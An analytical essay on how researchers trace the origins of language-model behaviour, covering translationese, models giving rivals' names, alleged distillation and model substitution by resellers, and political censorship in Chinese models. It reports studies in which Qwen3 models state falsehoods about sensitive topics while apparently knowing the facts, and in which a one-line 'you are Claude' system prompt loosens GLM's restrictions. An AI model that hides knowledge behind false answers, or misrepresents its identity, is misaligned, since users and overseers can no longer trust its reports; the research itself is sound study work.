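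In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied text that models wrote directly in languages other than English. They trained a classifier on European Parliament speeches to distinguish original German from German that people had translated from English, and it was more than 99% accurate on such speeches. When Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 wrote speeches in German, the classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. The figures for Spanish were 56.6% and 34.7%.

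Human readers only partly agreed with the classifier. In a small sample of sentences, a native speaker marked none of Gemini's German as translated but 37.5% of Llama's, almost the same share as the classifier. In Spanish, the human figure was 28.6% for both models, about half the classifier's figure for Gemini but not far below its figure for Llama. The classifier relied largely on the frequency of common words, such as *auch* ("also"), which a reader is unlikely to count. Readers mostly noticed odd words and combinations, so text with few of these can seem natural to them even when a classifier labels it as translated.

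Valentini and colleagues can't tell whether the models had learned from translated text or were carrying English patterns into German as they wrote. There is evidence that translated pretraining text would be enough to produce such patterns. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small models from scratch, with no tuning, on English text machine-translated from 24 languages. Models whose source languages had similar grammar were better at predicting each other's training text, so each had picked up a form of English that depended on its source language.

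Stiff wording is also a poor guide to a developer's nationality. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) compared models' descriptions of well-known subjects with Wikipedia articles in the same language. In Chinese, the sentence structures of Alibaba's Qwen2 were about twice as far from the human text as those of Meta's Llama 3.1 (20.7 and 10.3). Two samples of human text differed by 2.9. Qwen2's vocabulary was also further from the human text. Wikipedia is blocked in mainland China, so mainland usage may explain part of Qwen2's distance, but a reader who assumed the more natural Chinese came from the Chinese company would have been wrong.

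### One stiff sentence and four explanations

Ahmed and colleagues recorded a ChatGPT answer in simplified Chinese which said that the Communist Party's purpose "is to seek happiness for the Chinese people and rejuvenation for the Chinese nation". They supplied the English translation, so its stiffness is not evidence of how ChatGPT writes English. But if a chatbot produced exactly this sentence in reply to an English question, it could have learned to do so in at least four ways.

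The first possible explanation is translated pretraining text. Someone may have machine-translated Chinese web pages and published the results, which a developer then collected. Different programs would probably translate the slogan differently, for example as "work for the people's happiness" or "seek happiness for the people". This explanation would become more likely if an open corpus contained many such versions on unrelated sites and the base model produced a similar variety.

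English-language state media could have a similar effect, because Chinese outlets often translate official statements themselves. These translations are likely to reuse the same English wording. A researcher could therefore check whether the base model completes a translated sentence exactly, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese phrases. An exact match would suggest that the model had memorised a fixed English version, but would not show which site it came from.

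A third possibility is that the developer wrote approved answers in Chinese and translated them into English as tuning examples. The chat model should then be much more likely than its base model to produce the sentence. If the developer translated all its tuning examples, English answers about cooking or travel might also sound stiff. If only the political answers sound stiff, the developer may have translated just those, but state media in the corpus could also explain the stiffness.

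Finally, the model may have learned the slogan only in Chinese and carried its structure into English. This is the hardest explanation to test, because the researcher has to know that no English version was in the training data. One could train two copies of a model with a documented corpus, give only one Chinese articles containing the slogan, and ask both about the party in English. The Llama experiment came close to this, but it measured how favourable the English answers were to China, not whether they borrowed Chinese phrasing.

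The sentence could also be overdetermined, if a developer copied it from English state media into its tuning examples and the model had already learned the same slogan in Chinese. The wording alone would at most suggest that the sentence was translated from Chinese at some point, and wouldn't show whether anyone had trained the model to defend the party.

### Russian questions and models tuned for Ukraine

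The language of the question can also be a poor guide to which side a model will favour. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) found the reverse of the pattern people might expect, in which a model tuned for Ukrainian users resists Russian propaganda and one tuned for Russian users repeats it, especially in Russian.

The researchers compared Google's Gemma 3 with three models that other developers had built from it. Lapa and MamayLM are meant for Ukrainian users and Saiga for Russian ones. They ran all four models without a system prompt and asked about ten disputed claims, such as whether Ukrainians and Russians are one people. Each model had to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian government's narrative. They asked the questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with one version requesting a detailed analysis and another a quick reply.

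When asked for a detailed analysis in Russian, Lapa gave the factual position 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 70% for Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga. The gap was widest on Russia's claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, where Lapa gave the factual position 30% of the time and Saiga gave it 95% of the time.

On the detailed questions, the gaps between models varied by language. Lapa scored 9.5 points below the four-model average in English, 12 below in Ukrainian and 18.5 below in Russian. Saiga's lead over the average grew from 5.5 points in English to 9 in Russian, though some of that growth may come from Lapa's decline, which lowers the average.

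All four models share the same base, so the differences between them most likely come from later training. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's Russian training text may have included journalism that rebuts these claims, while Lapa's may have included little political material, so that its answers reflect what Gemma had already learned. They didn't examine the training data, so this is a guess. MamayLM's high score shows that two models meant for Ukrainian users can respond very differently to the same Russian questions.

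A model's answer can be unstable even within one language. Gemma's detailed analysis in Russian concluded that the evidence was much stronger for Ukrainians being a distinct nation, but then gave that position only 35%. When the researchers asked for a quick reply, also in Russian, Gemma gave it 75%.

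## Answers that name another company's policy or model

In December 2023, a user posted a screenshot in which xAI's chatbot Grok said it could not fulfil a request because "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy", according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk's new Grok AI busted using OpenAI ChatGPT responses*. OpenAI is a competitor, and its policies don't apply to Grok. The Hindu reported a second screenshot, in which Grok told a user to contact OpenAI's support team.

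When an answer names a rival, the name could come from ordinary web text or from deliberate training on the rival's outputs, or the rival's model could have written the answer. The name alone doesn't show which, though it looks like much stronger evidence than an apology or a slogan.

### What Grok's refusal could establish

Some users suspected that xAI had copied OpenAI's code. Copied code is unlikely to explain the refusal, because a model gets its phrases from its training text and prompt, not from the software that trains it. Wccftech's *Why is Elon Musk's Grok AI regurgitating ChatGPT's responses verbatim* more plausibly concluded that xAI had trained Grok on ChatGPT's responses. Others thought xAI might have tuned Grok on open datasets of such responses.

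Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied on 9 December that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in its web data. He called the problem very rare and said xAI had used no OpenAI code. The Daily Dot reported that many people remained unconvinced.

The quotation alone makes it very likely that Grok had learned from text linking refusals to OpenAI's policies. It can't show whether xAI used that text in pretraining or tuning, or whether anyone included it on purpose.

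The wording suggests how old the text was. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records that the company merged its "use case" and content policies into a single set of usage policies on 15 February 2023. Grok was therefore using a name ten months out of date, which fits text from ChatGPT's first months better than a current OpenAI document. However, the phrase could appear in both old web pages and an old tuning dataset.

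Babuschkin's explanation is plausible, and DeepSeek has said something similar about V3's web data. But the explanation comes from xAI, for which an accident was less embarrassing than copying. Outsiders could not see the training data in 2023, whereas they could read the system prompt when Grok ignored sources critical of Musk in 2025.

### How one company's tuning becomes another's data

OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to refuse certain requests and to introduce itself as OpenAI's model. Users then posted its replies on forums, blogs and social media, where web crawlers collected them. A model that another company pretrains on those pages learns that an AI assistant's refusal often mentions OpenAI. If that company's own tuning includes few examples with the new model's name, the model may use the name that appeared most often in its training data.

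The phrase's origin, tuning or data, therefore depends on which company's training is meant. ChatGPT's refusal came from OpenAI's tuning. If Babuschkin is right, the same words in Grok came from xAI's training data, because removing the copied replies would have removed the phrase. xAI's tuning could also be an origin, since more examples naming xAI might have prevented the mistake.

A model may use another assistant's name without having been trained on that assistant's replies. A commenter on the online survey *Some models don’t identify with their official name* wrote that some models trained on text from before 2022 identify as Siri or Alexa if their tuning examples give them no name. The commenter offered no data, but the idea is reasonable, because a model can learn from news articles that Siri is an assistant's name.

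### Models that give the wrong name

The survey's author asked 102 models 32 questions, including "What is your name?", Chinese translations and simple greetings. The author sent them without a system prompt through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and repeated some to get about 56 answers per model. The author excluded another 25 models because every available provider added hidden instructions. Software then searched the answers and any visible reasoning for other models' names.

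The author reports in the introduction that 36 models gave another model's name at least once, but gives the number as 38 in the results. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 39%.

However, a model that gives a wrong name in only 1% of its answers still has a 43% chance of doing so at least once in 56 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁶). A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The overall rate was about 8%, so a minority of models made most of the mistakes.

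Claude's mistakes often depended on the language. In the first survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one Chinese question by calling itself ChatGPT and another by naming DeepSeek as its developer. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, and one of Anthropic's models introduced itself as Alibaba's Qwen.

The second survey found about the same rates of such answers for both Claude models on Anthropic's own service as through OpenRouter and Amazon. Anthropic's service involves no reseller, so the answers there can't come from a reseller substituting a cheaper Chinese model, as a customer might suspect. The rate for Opus 4.8 was significantly higher on Google's cloud service, which the author doesn't explain.

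Web text is a more likely cause, since an AI assistant's answer that appears online in Chinese is more likely than one in English to come from DeepSeek or Qwen. Uneven tuning may also contribute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models never gave a wrong name in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Perhaps developers teach a model its name most thoroughly in their main languages, so the web text influences its answers more in other languages. Nobody has tested this by retraining the models.

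APIYI, which sells access to AI models, tells customers that a Claude model calling itself Qwen isn't fake. The results from Anthropic's own service show that this can be true, but APIYI has an interest in saying so, and a seller that had substituted Qwen could give the same explanation.

The question can also suggest the answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a version of GPT-4o became confused about its identity when researchers asked which version of Claude it was. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed similar confusion. A screenshot that leaves out the question may therefore hide why the model gave another company's name.

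### Telling a model that it is Claude

In July 2026, after users reported that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had called themselves Claude, researchers tested whether the name affected anything else. They added one line to the system prompt telling each of seven models which model it was, then asked about six subjects restricted in China.

GLM gave uncensored answers 17% of the time under its default identity and 85% of the time when told it was Claude. Telling it only that a Western laboratory had developed it raised the rate to between 62% and 81%. GLM's restrictions therefore seem to be tuned behaviour that depends partly on which company the model is told made it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gave no uncensored answers under any name. Kimi's results were mostly due to a filter, which blocked 40 of 48 requests whatever the system prompt said.

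Telling Kimi to be Claude had little effect on its style. In a separate test of honesty, the real Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers. Kimi used them in 11%, with or without the instruction, while GLM's rate rose from 12% to 42% with it. The researchers picked the phrases by hand, so this comparison was exploratory.

Other evidence suggests that Kimi does write like Claude. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could guess which company's model had written a story, news article or opinion piece. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's. Kimi may resemble Claude in longer pieces but not in short replies about honesty, or the guessing models may rely on features other than the hand-picked phrases.

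Kimi also soon stopped claiming to be Claude. On 17 July, when given no identity, it called itself Claude in 4 of 10 attempts. Three days later, the researchers repeated several of the tests and found no such claims in 40 attempts. Moonshot may have changed the system prompt or the model, but either change could have removed the name without removing anything else the model had learned from Claude's text.

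### Whether the name identifies the model it learned from

The surveys give some support to deliberate training, or distillation, because a few models repeat the same wrong name. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, but those names covered more than a dozen identities. A consistent wrong name suggests a concentrated source, though that source could be web text.

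The company or model named in an answer doesn't always match the alleged source of the training data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable for Kimi K3 but data from GPT-4o for Kimi K2. Yet when K2 gives a wrong name, it is nearly always Claude. Moonshot may have used outputs from both Claude and GPT-4o, or K2 may have learned the name from the web.

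Style can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba used Claude's outputs to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but the models in Desai and colleagues' study usually mistook the later Qwen3.8's writing for GPT's.

A company that deliberately trains its model on Claude's answers can first replace "Claude" with its own model's name, so the absence of a rival's name is poor evidence that no distillation took place. A rival's name in an answer may only mean that nobody cleaned the data.

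### When another model wrote the answer

Sometimes the unexpected name is correct. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Each model has its own habits, and 40 answers were enough to pick the right one of 94 models 92.5% of the time. Parikh then tested 96 endpoints (particular providers' versions of a model), and 92 matched the model the provider claimed to offer.

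One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4, and it called itself Gemma 4 in two of three attempts. OpenRouter billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages, the same as for Gemma 4, compared with 15, 40 and 21 for Llama. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts. The answers and the billing both supported the name, which would have been weak evidence by itself.

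Another endpoint, sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, named Google as its trainer in its reasoning. But it named DeepSeek in its answers, and its token counts were consistent with DeepSeek's model plus some added text. Parikh left that case unresolved.

Substitution seems more common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three such resellers, and 11 failed to match the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled a small version of GLM-4. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so error alone would explain only about one of the 11 failures. The researchers still treat a match as supporting a particular model's identity but not proving it.

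They also found 187 research papers that had used such resellers. Anyone who studies political refusals through a reseller could attribute one company's tuning to another.

Developers may also substitute another company's model for their own. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. It also accuses DeepSeek of forwarding requests from some users of coding tools. If the allegation about Moonshot is true, the statement "I am Claude" may have been accurate in some replies displayed as Kimi's.

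### What would separate these explanations

Each explanation predicts different results from checks outside the conversation.

| Check | Web text | Deliberate training | Another model served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the advertised model's released weights | Name remains | Name remains | Name disappears, unless the model also learned it |
| Compare billed token counts | Match the advertised model | Match the advertised model | May match the other model |
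| Examine the developer's training data | Copied replies on web pages | Replies collected from the other model | Neither is necessary |
| Examine the other company's account records | No link to the developer needed | Bulk requests from the developer or its suppliers | Customers' requests arriving as they send them |

Token counts can miss a substitution if the seller calculates the bill as though it had used the advertised model. Running the weights is a stronger test for substitution, but it can't show whether the name came from web text or deliberate training, because both leave it in the weights. Only records of how the developer obtained and used the text can show that.

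Account and network records are stronger evidence than a name in a model's answer because they come from the requests themselves. A model can learn the word "Claude" from a blog post, but a record of 300,000 customer requests reaching Anthropic's servers means that someone sent them. Records can also show when the requests arrived and who controlled the accounts. Anthropic relied on such records for its February accusation against DeepSeek.

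Such records can still mislead, because an account's traffic doesn't necessarily come from one company. Anthropic says that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. As in February, outsiders have only Anthropic's own statements to rely on, and even complete account records wouldn't show which models a company had trained on Claude's answers.

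## Comparisons that separate data, tuning and filters

Outsiders seldom see a company's records, but they can change one part of a chat service, or compare two systems that share some parts, and check whether the answers differ. Nearly every such comparison also involves some other difference.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed | What the result can count against | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
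| App, API and local copy | Weights | Filters, system prompt, web search | The weights as the only origin, if answers differ | The versions may differ |
| Base and chat model | Pretraining | Tuning | The corpus as the only origin, if answers differ | Base models may contain chat text |
| Exchanged tuning data | Base model or tuning data, in turn | The other one | Whichever makes little difference | Base models differ in design as well as data |
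| Two languages | Model and service | Language of the question | A cause that works equally in all languages, if answers differ | Data, tuning and filters can all vary by language |
| Two developers | Question | Data, tuning, filters and instructions together | Anything the developers share, if answers differ | No single part is isolated |
| Repeated questions | Model and question | Random sampling | A gap in the data, if some answers are correct | Conflicting training text also gives mixed answers |
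| Search of training data | Everything | Nothing | Memorised wording, if a full search finds no match | Matching text may not have caused the answer |

### The app, the API and a local copy

A company may offer a model through its app or website and through an API, which lets other programs send it questions. Users can also run an open-weight model themselves. When all the copies use the same weights, a consistent difference between their answers must come from something outside the weights, such as a filter, a system prompt, web search or the sampling settings.

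*China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes tests in which DeepSeek avoided questions about Tiananmen and the 2019 Hong Kong protests and deleted its own answers. It also relays a report from an X user who ran DeepSeek locally and got propaganda lines in reply. A filter could have deleted the answers, but it can't have produced the propaganda on the user's own machine. In the app, the filter may have hidden some answers that already followed the official line.

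One user's report is weak evidence, and it isn't clear which model the user ran. The full R1 is far too large for an ordinary computer, so people at home usually run a smaller model distilled from it, which has different weights. *R1dacted* is more reliable because it tested R1's own weights outside DeepSeek's service and still found heavy censorship.

If a refusal disappears when researchers run the same version of the model locally, the weights alone were not enough to produce it. If the refusal remains, the weights were enough, but the company may also have a filter that blocks the same question.

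Using the API instead of the app doesn't reliably remove the filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reached Alibaba's Qwen3 Max through OpenRouter and got HTTP 400 errors on sensitive prompts. The code only means that a server rejected the request, but if ordinary questions go through, a filter is the likely explanation. The study used only cloud services and acknowledges that it may not fully separate the services' restrictions from those in the model's weights.

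An API test can also miss restrictions that exist only in the app. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found censorship of single responses, whole conversations and accounts. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes suggested a new topic and then erased the earlier conversation from the user's history. Pan and Xu's main results, which came from APIs, covered only single responses.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, compared the websites and APIs of two American services, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025. They sent 100 statements about subjects such as religion, politics and sexuality once through each route, which gave 100 pairs of answers for each service. Two of the researchers judged the pairs together, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them separately. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs each judge considered one answer more restricted than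 the other.

| Judge | Gemini: website | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: website | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. Their own judgements hardly support this, since a split of 6 to 4 could easily be chance. Even a split as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time if neither route were more restrictive.

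Claude's results are too lopsided to be due to chance, but its judgements of restriction in ChatGPT's answers agreed with the researchers' only 14% of the time. ChatGPT's website answers were about twice as long as its API answers, which left more room for warnings and caveats that Claude may have counted as restrictions. A separate classifier labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as restricted and 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, the API figure was higher, at 89% compared with 78% for the website. The study's combined figures, 82% for the websites and 58% for the APIs, don't show this reversal.

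Even a real difference between the API and website answers might not come from a filter. Through the API, the researchers used a system prompt telling the model to act as an expert. On the websites, they had to put the same sentence in the user's message, and the company's own system prompt could still affect the answer. They also sent each statement only once per route, so they couldn't measure how much API answers to the same statement vary by chance.

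### The same model before and after tuning

Researchers can bypass the company's filter by running a base model and its chat version on their own machines. Both models have the same pretraining, so if only the chat model refuses a question, tuning is at least part of the cause. A similar comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share a base model, suggested that later training caused most of R1's censorship.

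However, a base model doesn't reliably answer questions, and might follow one about Tiananmen with more exam questions. Researchers can give it the opening of an answer instead, but then the two models no longer receive the same prompt. If the base model doesn't clearly repeat the official line, the reason may be the prompt's format rather than the content of the training data.

Newer base models may also have learned to refuse like chat models, either from chatbot replies on the web or from instructions and answers that some developers add near the end of pretraining. If the base and chat models both refuse, the comparison can make the developer's tuning look less important than it was, because either stage alone might have produced the refusal.

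Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared models by their activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text), without reading their answers. They trained a public model to reproduce the activations of a related tuned model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model could learn how the tuned model handled everyday requests, but probably not how it handled rare subjects. The researchers then looked for remaining differences between the two on 518 groups of ten new prompts.

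For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the difference on politically sensitive Chinese topics was 5.0 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. For DeepSeek-7B it was 0.9, below the researchers' threshold of 1.6 for unusual results. These topics did not stand out when the researchers compared a base and a tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, which makes it less likely that every tuned model processes Chinese politics unusually. The researchers examined the weights directly, so no filter was involved.

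The method measures activations before the model writes anything, so it can't distinguish a model that is about to refuse from one that is about to give the official line. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning but say they can't tell whether anyone intended it. They also say the public model in the censorship tests came from the same family as the Chinese model but wasn't its direct ancestor. Some of the difference could therefore come from pretraining.

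### Exchanging the tuning data

Comparing one base model with its chat version can't show whether the same tuning would affect another base model the same way. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping tuning data between two models. They studied cognitive biases rather than censorship. One example is the framing effect, in which a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with a 10% death rate.

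The researchers chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data is public, because ordinary tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort logical judgements, tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and tuned T5 scored 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers tuned each base model on its original dataset and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds. They then measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models.

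Models' biases were more like those of models with the same base than those of models with the same tuning data, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the tuning data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as models become closer to their own group than to the other one. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets.

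This counts against tuning data as the main source of these biases, although 0.104 is still a low score, so the groups overlapped a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of their pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues trained only a limited set of added weights and cut one tuning dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have weakened the effect of tuning. However, the Llama and Mistral versions had full tuning and still grouped by base model.

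Tuning can still cause political censorship. Neither dataset was meant to create or remove the biases the researchers measured, but a developer can train a model directly on refusals about Taiwan. In *R1dacted*'s experiment, 30 targeted examples were enough to make a small model censor most new questions on the subject. General tuning may leave most of a base model's behavior unchanged, even if targeted tuning can override it.

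The same design could test political refusals. The table gives invented refusal rates for two base models, each tuned on two datasets.

| | Tuning data with political refusals | Tuning data without them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 80% | 10% |
| Base model B | 75% | 5% |

Changing the tuning data shifts the refusal rate by 70 percentage points, while changing the base model shifts it by only 5, so tuning would be the main origin. Suppose instead that model A refused 80% of the time after tuning with the political examples, and the other three combinations of model and tuning refused 5% of the time. The refusals would then require both model A and the political examples, so both would be origins.

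DeepSeek came close to such an exchange when it trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's outputs. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) leaves this model out of its main tests because it produced falsehoods much less often than R1, and suggests that its uncensored Llama base may be the reason. But the outputs DeepSeek used may have included few political answers, in which case the tuning differed as well as the base.

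### Comparing languages and developers

Pan and Xu compared how often models refused to answer across languages and developers. They asked each of their 145 questions in 100 separate conversations for most models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the five American models 0% to 2.8%. Models generally refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that differences in training data can't fully explain why the Chinese models refused more.

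Comparing a model's answers across languages can understate the effect of biased training data, because the bias can carry over from one language to another. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on Chinese state media, its English answers also became more favourable to China. Suppose, with invented figures, that biased training data adds 30 percentage points to a model's refusal rate in Chinese and 25 in English. The gap between languages would be only 5 points, although the data had a large effect in both.

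Tuning can also make the data seem to have more effect than it does. If a developer trained its model to refuse mainly in Chinese, the model would show a large language gap even without any bias in the corpus. A filter with different rules for each language could do the same. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't show whether the data had an effect.

The wording of some questions also changed with the language. In Pan and Xu's list of prompts, one question is about the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese but the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. Another is about the Republic of China in Chinese and Taiwan in English. A third refers to China's "internet commentators" in Chinese and, in English, to the "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post in support of the government. A filter that looks for particular words might treat these versions differently.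 Only a few of the 145 questions have such mismatches, so the effect on the averages is probably small.

Pan and Xu's second test used 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often than they refused the full set, and the gap with the American models was much smaller. This is good evidence against a general explanation such as weaker technology, which should have affected all subjects.

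This comparison is weaker evidence against missing training data. The researchers chose the less sensitive topics themselves and then checked that information about them was available on Baidu, a Chinese search engine subject to censorship. Chinese websites could still discuss these topics, which left more text for developers to collect, so a model that refused only because of gaps in its data would also refuse questions about them less often.

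Counting refusals can't settle this either, because the counts don't show whether data, tuning or a filter caused each refusal. Pan and Xu also compared models from different companies, so the data, tuning and filters all differed at once. Their view that Chinese companies restrict political answers on purpose is plausible, but comparisons such as R1 with V3 give better evidence of tuning's effect.

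Comparisons between countries can also depend on how researchers group the models. Liu and colleagues classify models by the location of the developer's headquarters but put open-weight models in a separate group. They say moving Qwen2.5-7B from that group to the Chinese one matters for their overall comparison between countries. The move doesn't affect comparisons within one model, such as how it answers the same request when the scenario is set in China and when it is set in a democracy.

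Noels and colleagues covered more languages and developers. They tested 14 models in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each supported. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused especially often in Russian. But DeepSeek, Qwen and France's Mistral refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese. If a model's refusals came mainly from censored text in its developer's language, DeepSeek and Qwen should have refused most often in Chinese.

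DeepSeek and Qwen also refused more questions about political figures born in China than about those born elsewhere, and the Russian models refused the most questions about those born in Russia. This suggests that developers or regulators pay special attention to domestic politics, but censored training data could have a similar effect.

Noels and colleagues assumed that all refusals other than error messages and fixed replies came from tuning. But when they examined the answers, they found that in some of these refusals the model replied only that it didn't know the person, which could be because the training data contained little information about that person.

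Counting refusals also misses other forms of restriction. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, for example, rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out accusations against them that most other models mentioned. The researchers counted an omission only when at least 80% of the models had made the same point. For accusations and praise related to international crimes, only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures met this standard, so one person could change the result by 11 percentage points. Wenxiaoyan also gave shorter answers than most models, which left less room for criticism of anyone.

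### Checking whether the model has the information

A false answer may mean that the model never learned the facts, or that something stops it from giving them. Asking the same question many times can help distinguish these explanations. If a model usually says something false about an event but occasionally gives specific, correct details, its training data must have contained some of the facts.

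Casademunt and colleagues found this pattern in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Their main tests used 90 questions on 12 subjects sensitive in China, including Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and the treatment of Uyghurs. They prepared more than 1,500 facts that correct answers might include, such as the Goddess of Democracy statue and "Tank Man" for a question about symbols of the Tiananmen protests. The models often contradicted these facts but sometimes stated them.

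This counts against a simple gap in the data, since a model is unlikely to produce the name of a particular statue by chance. It doesn't rule out a biased corpus. If 90% of the relevant training text gave the official account and 10% contradicted it, a model could give mostly official answers and a few accurate ones without any tuning to hide the facts.

Other results make suppression through tuning more likely. The researchers tried to get more truthful answers by changing the prompt, the way the model generated text or the weights. One of the most effective methods was further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Since this training didn't teach the models about Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, they must already have learned the facts they now gave. The models were also almost as accurate as an uncensored model at judging whether their own answers were false.

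No method removed all the false answers, and some of those that remained may come from real gaps in what Qwen3 learned. The rates also don't show how often Qwen3 has learned the truth about sensitive subjects in general. The researchers started with 960 questions and kept the ones it answered least accurately, but they preferred questions that got a mixture of true and false answers over ones it always refused. This makes the questions useful for studying hidden knowledge but unrepresentative of what users ask.

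A lack of correct answers is harder to interpret. A model that gives the correct answer 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never giving it in ten attempts (0.95¹⁰), but only a 0.6% chance in 100 attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰). A researcher who stops after ten attempts could easily mistake suppressed knowledge for missing knowledge.

Pan and Xu's repeated conversations could help with such cases. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, even though the question described him as a Nobel Peace Prize winner. If the same model correctly described his political writing in another of its 100 conversations, a complete gap in its data could not explain the mistake.

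Noels and colleagues, by contrast, excluded false descriptions, which made up 8.8% of the responses in their study, because they thought developers were unlikely to make a model invent facts on purpose. That may be right for obscure politicians, but the Qwen3 results suggest that tuning can lead to false answers as well as refusals, so a study that excludes false answers could miss some censorship.

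### Searching open training data

When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for text that a model might have learned from. A match between that text and the model's answer doesn't prove where the answer came from, because a search doesn't change the model and so can't show what it would have written without the text.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They used language models to classify samples of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, compared with 2.5% of the tuning documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3, with the highest ratio in OLMo 3's supervised tuning examples.

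The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. To score the data, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, and divided the result by the total of both. If 60 documents supported a policy and 20 opposed it, the score would be 0.5. To measure the models' opinions, they used 239 statements from European voting guides, with 72 versions of each statement and 30 answers to each version.

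Across the eight issues, the scores for the data and the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Ceron and colleagues say this doesn't establish cause. One reason is that the pretraining datasets were very similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, even though the researchers had chosen models whose training data didn't overlap.

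A model's opinions can therefore match data it never learned from. The opinions of OLMo 3's base model correlated at 0.92 with its main pretraining dataset. If another company's dataset correlates at 0.96 with that one, its correlation with OLMo 3's opinions must be at least 0.77 (0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²))). A researcher who had only the other company's data would see a strong match and might wrongly conclude that this data had shaped OLMo 3.

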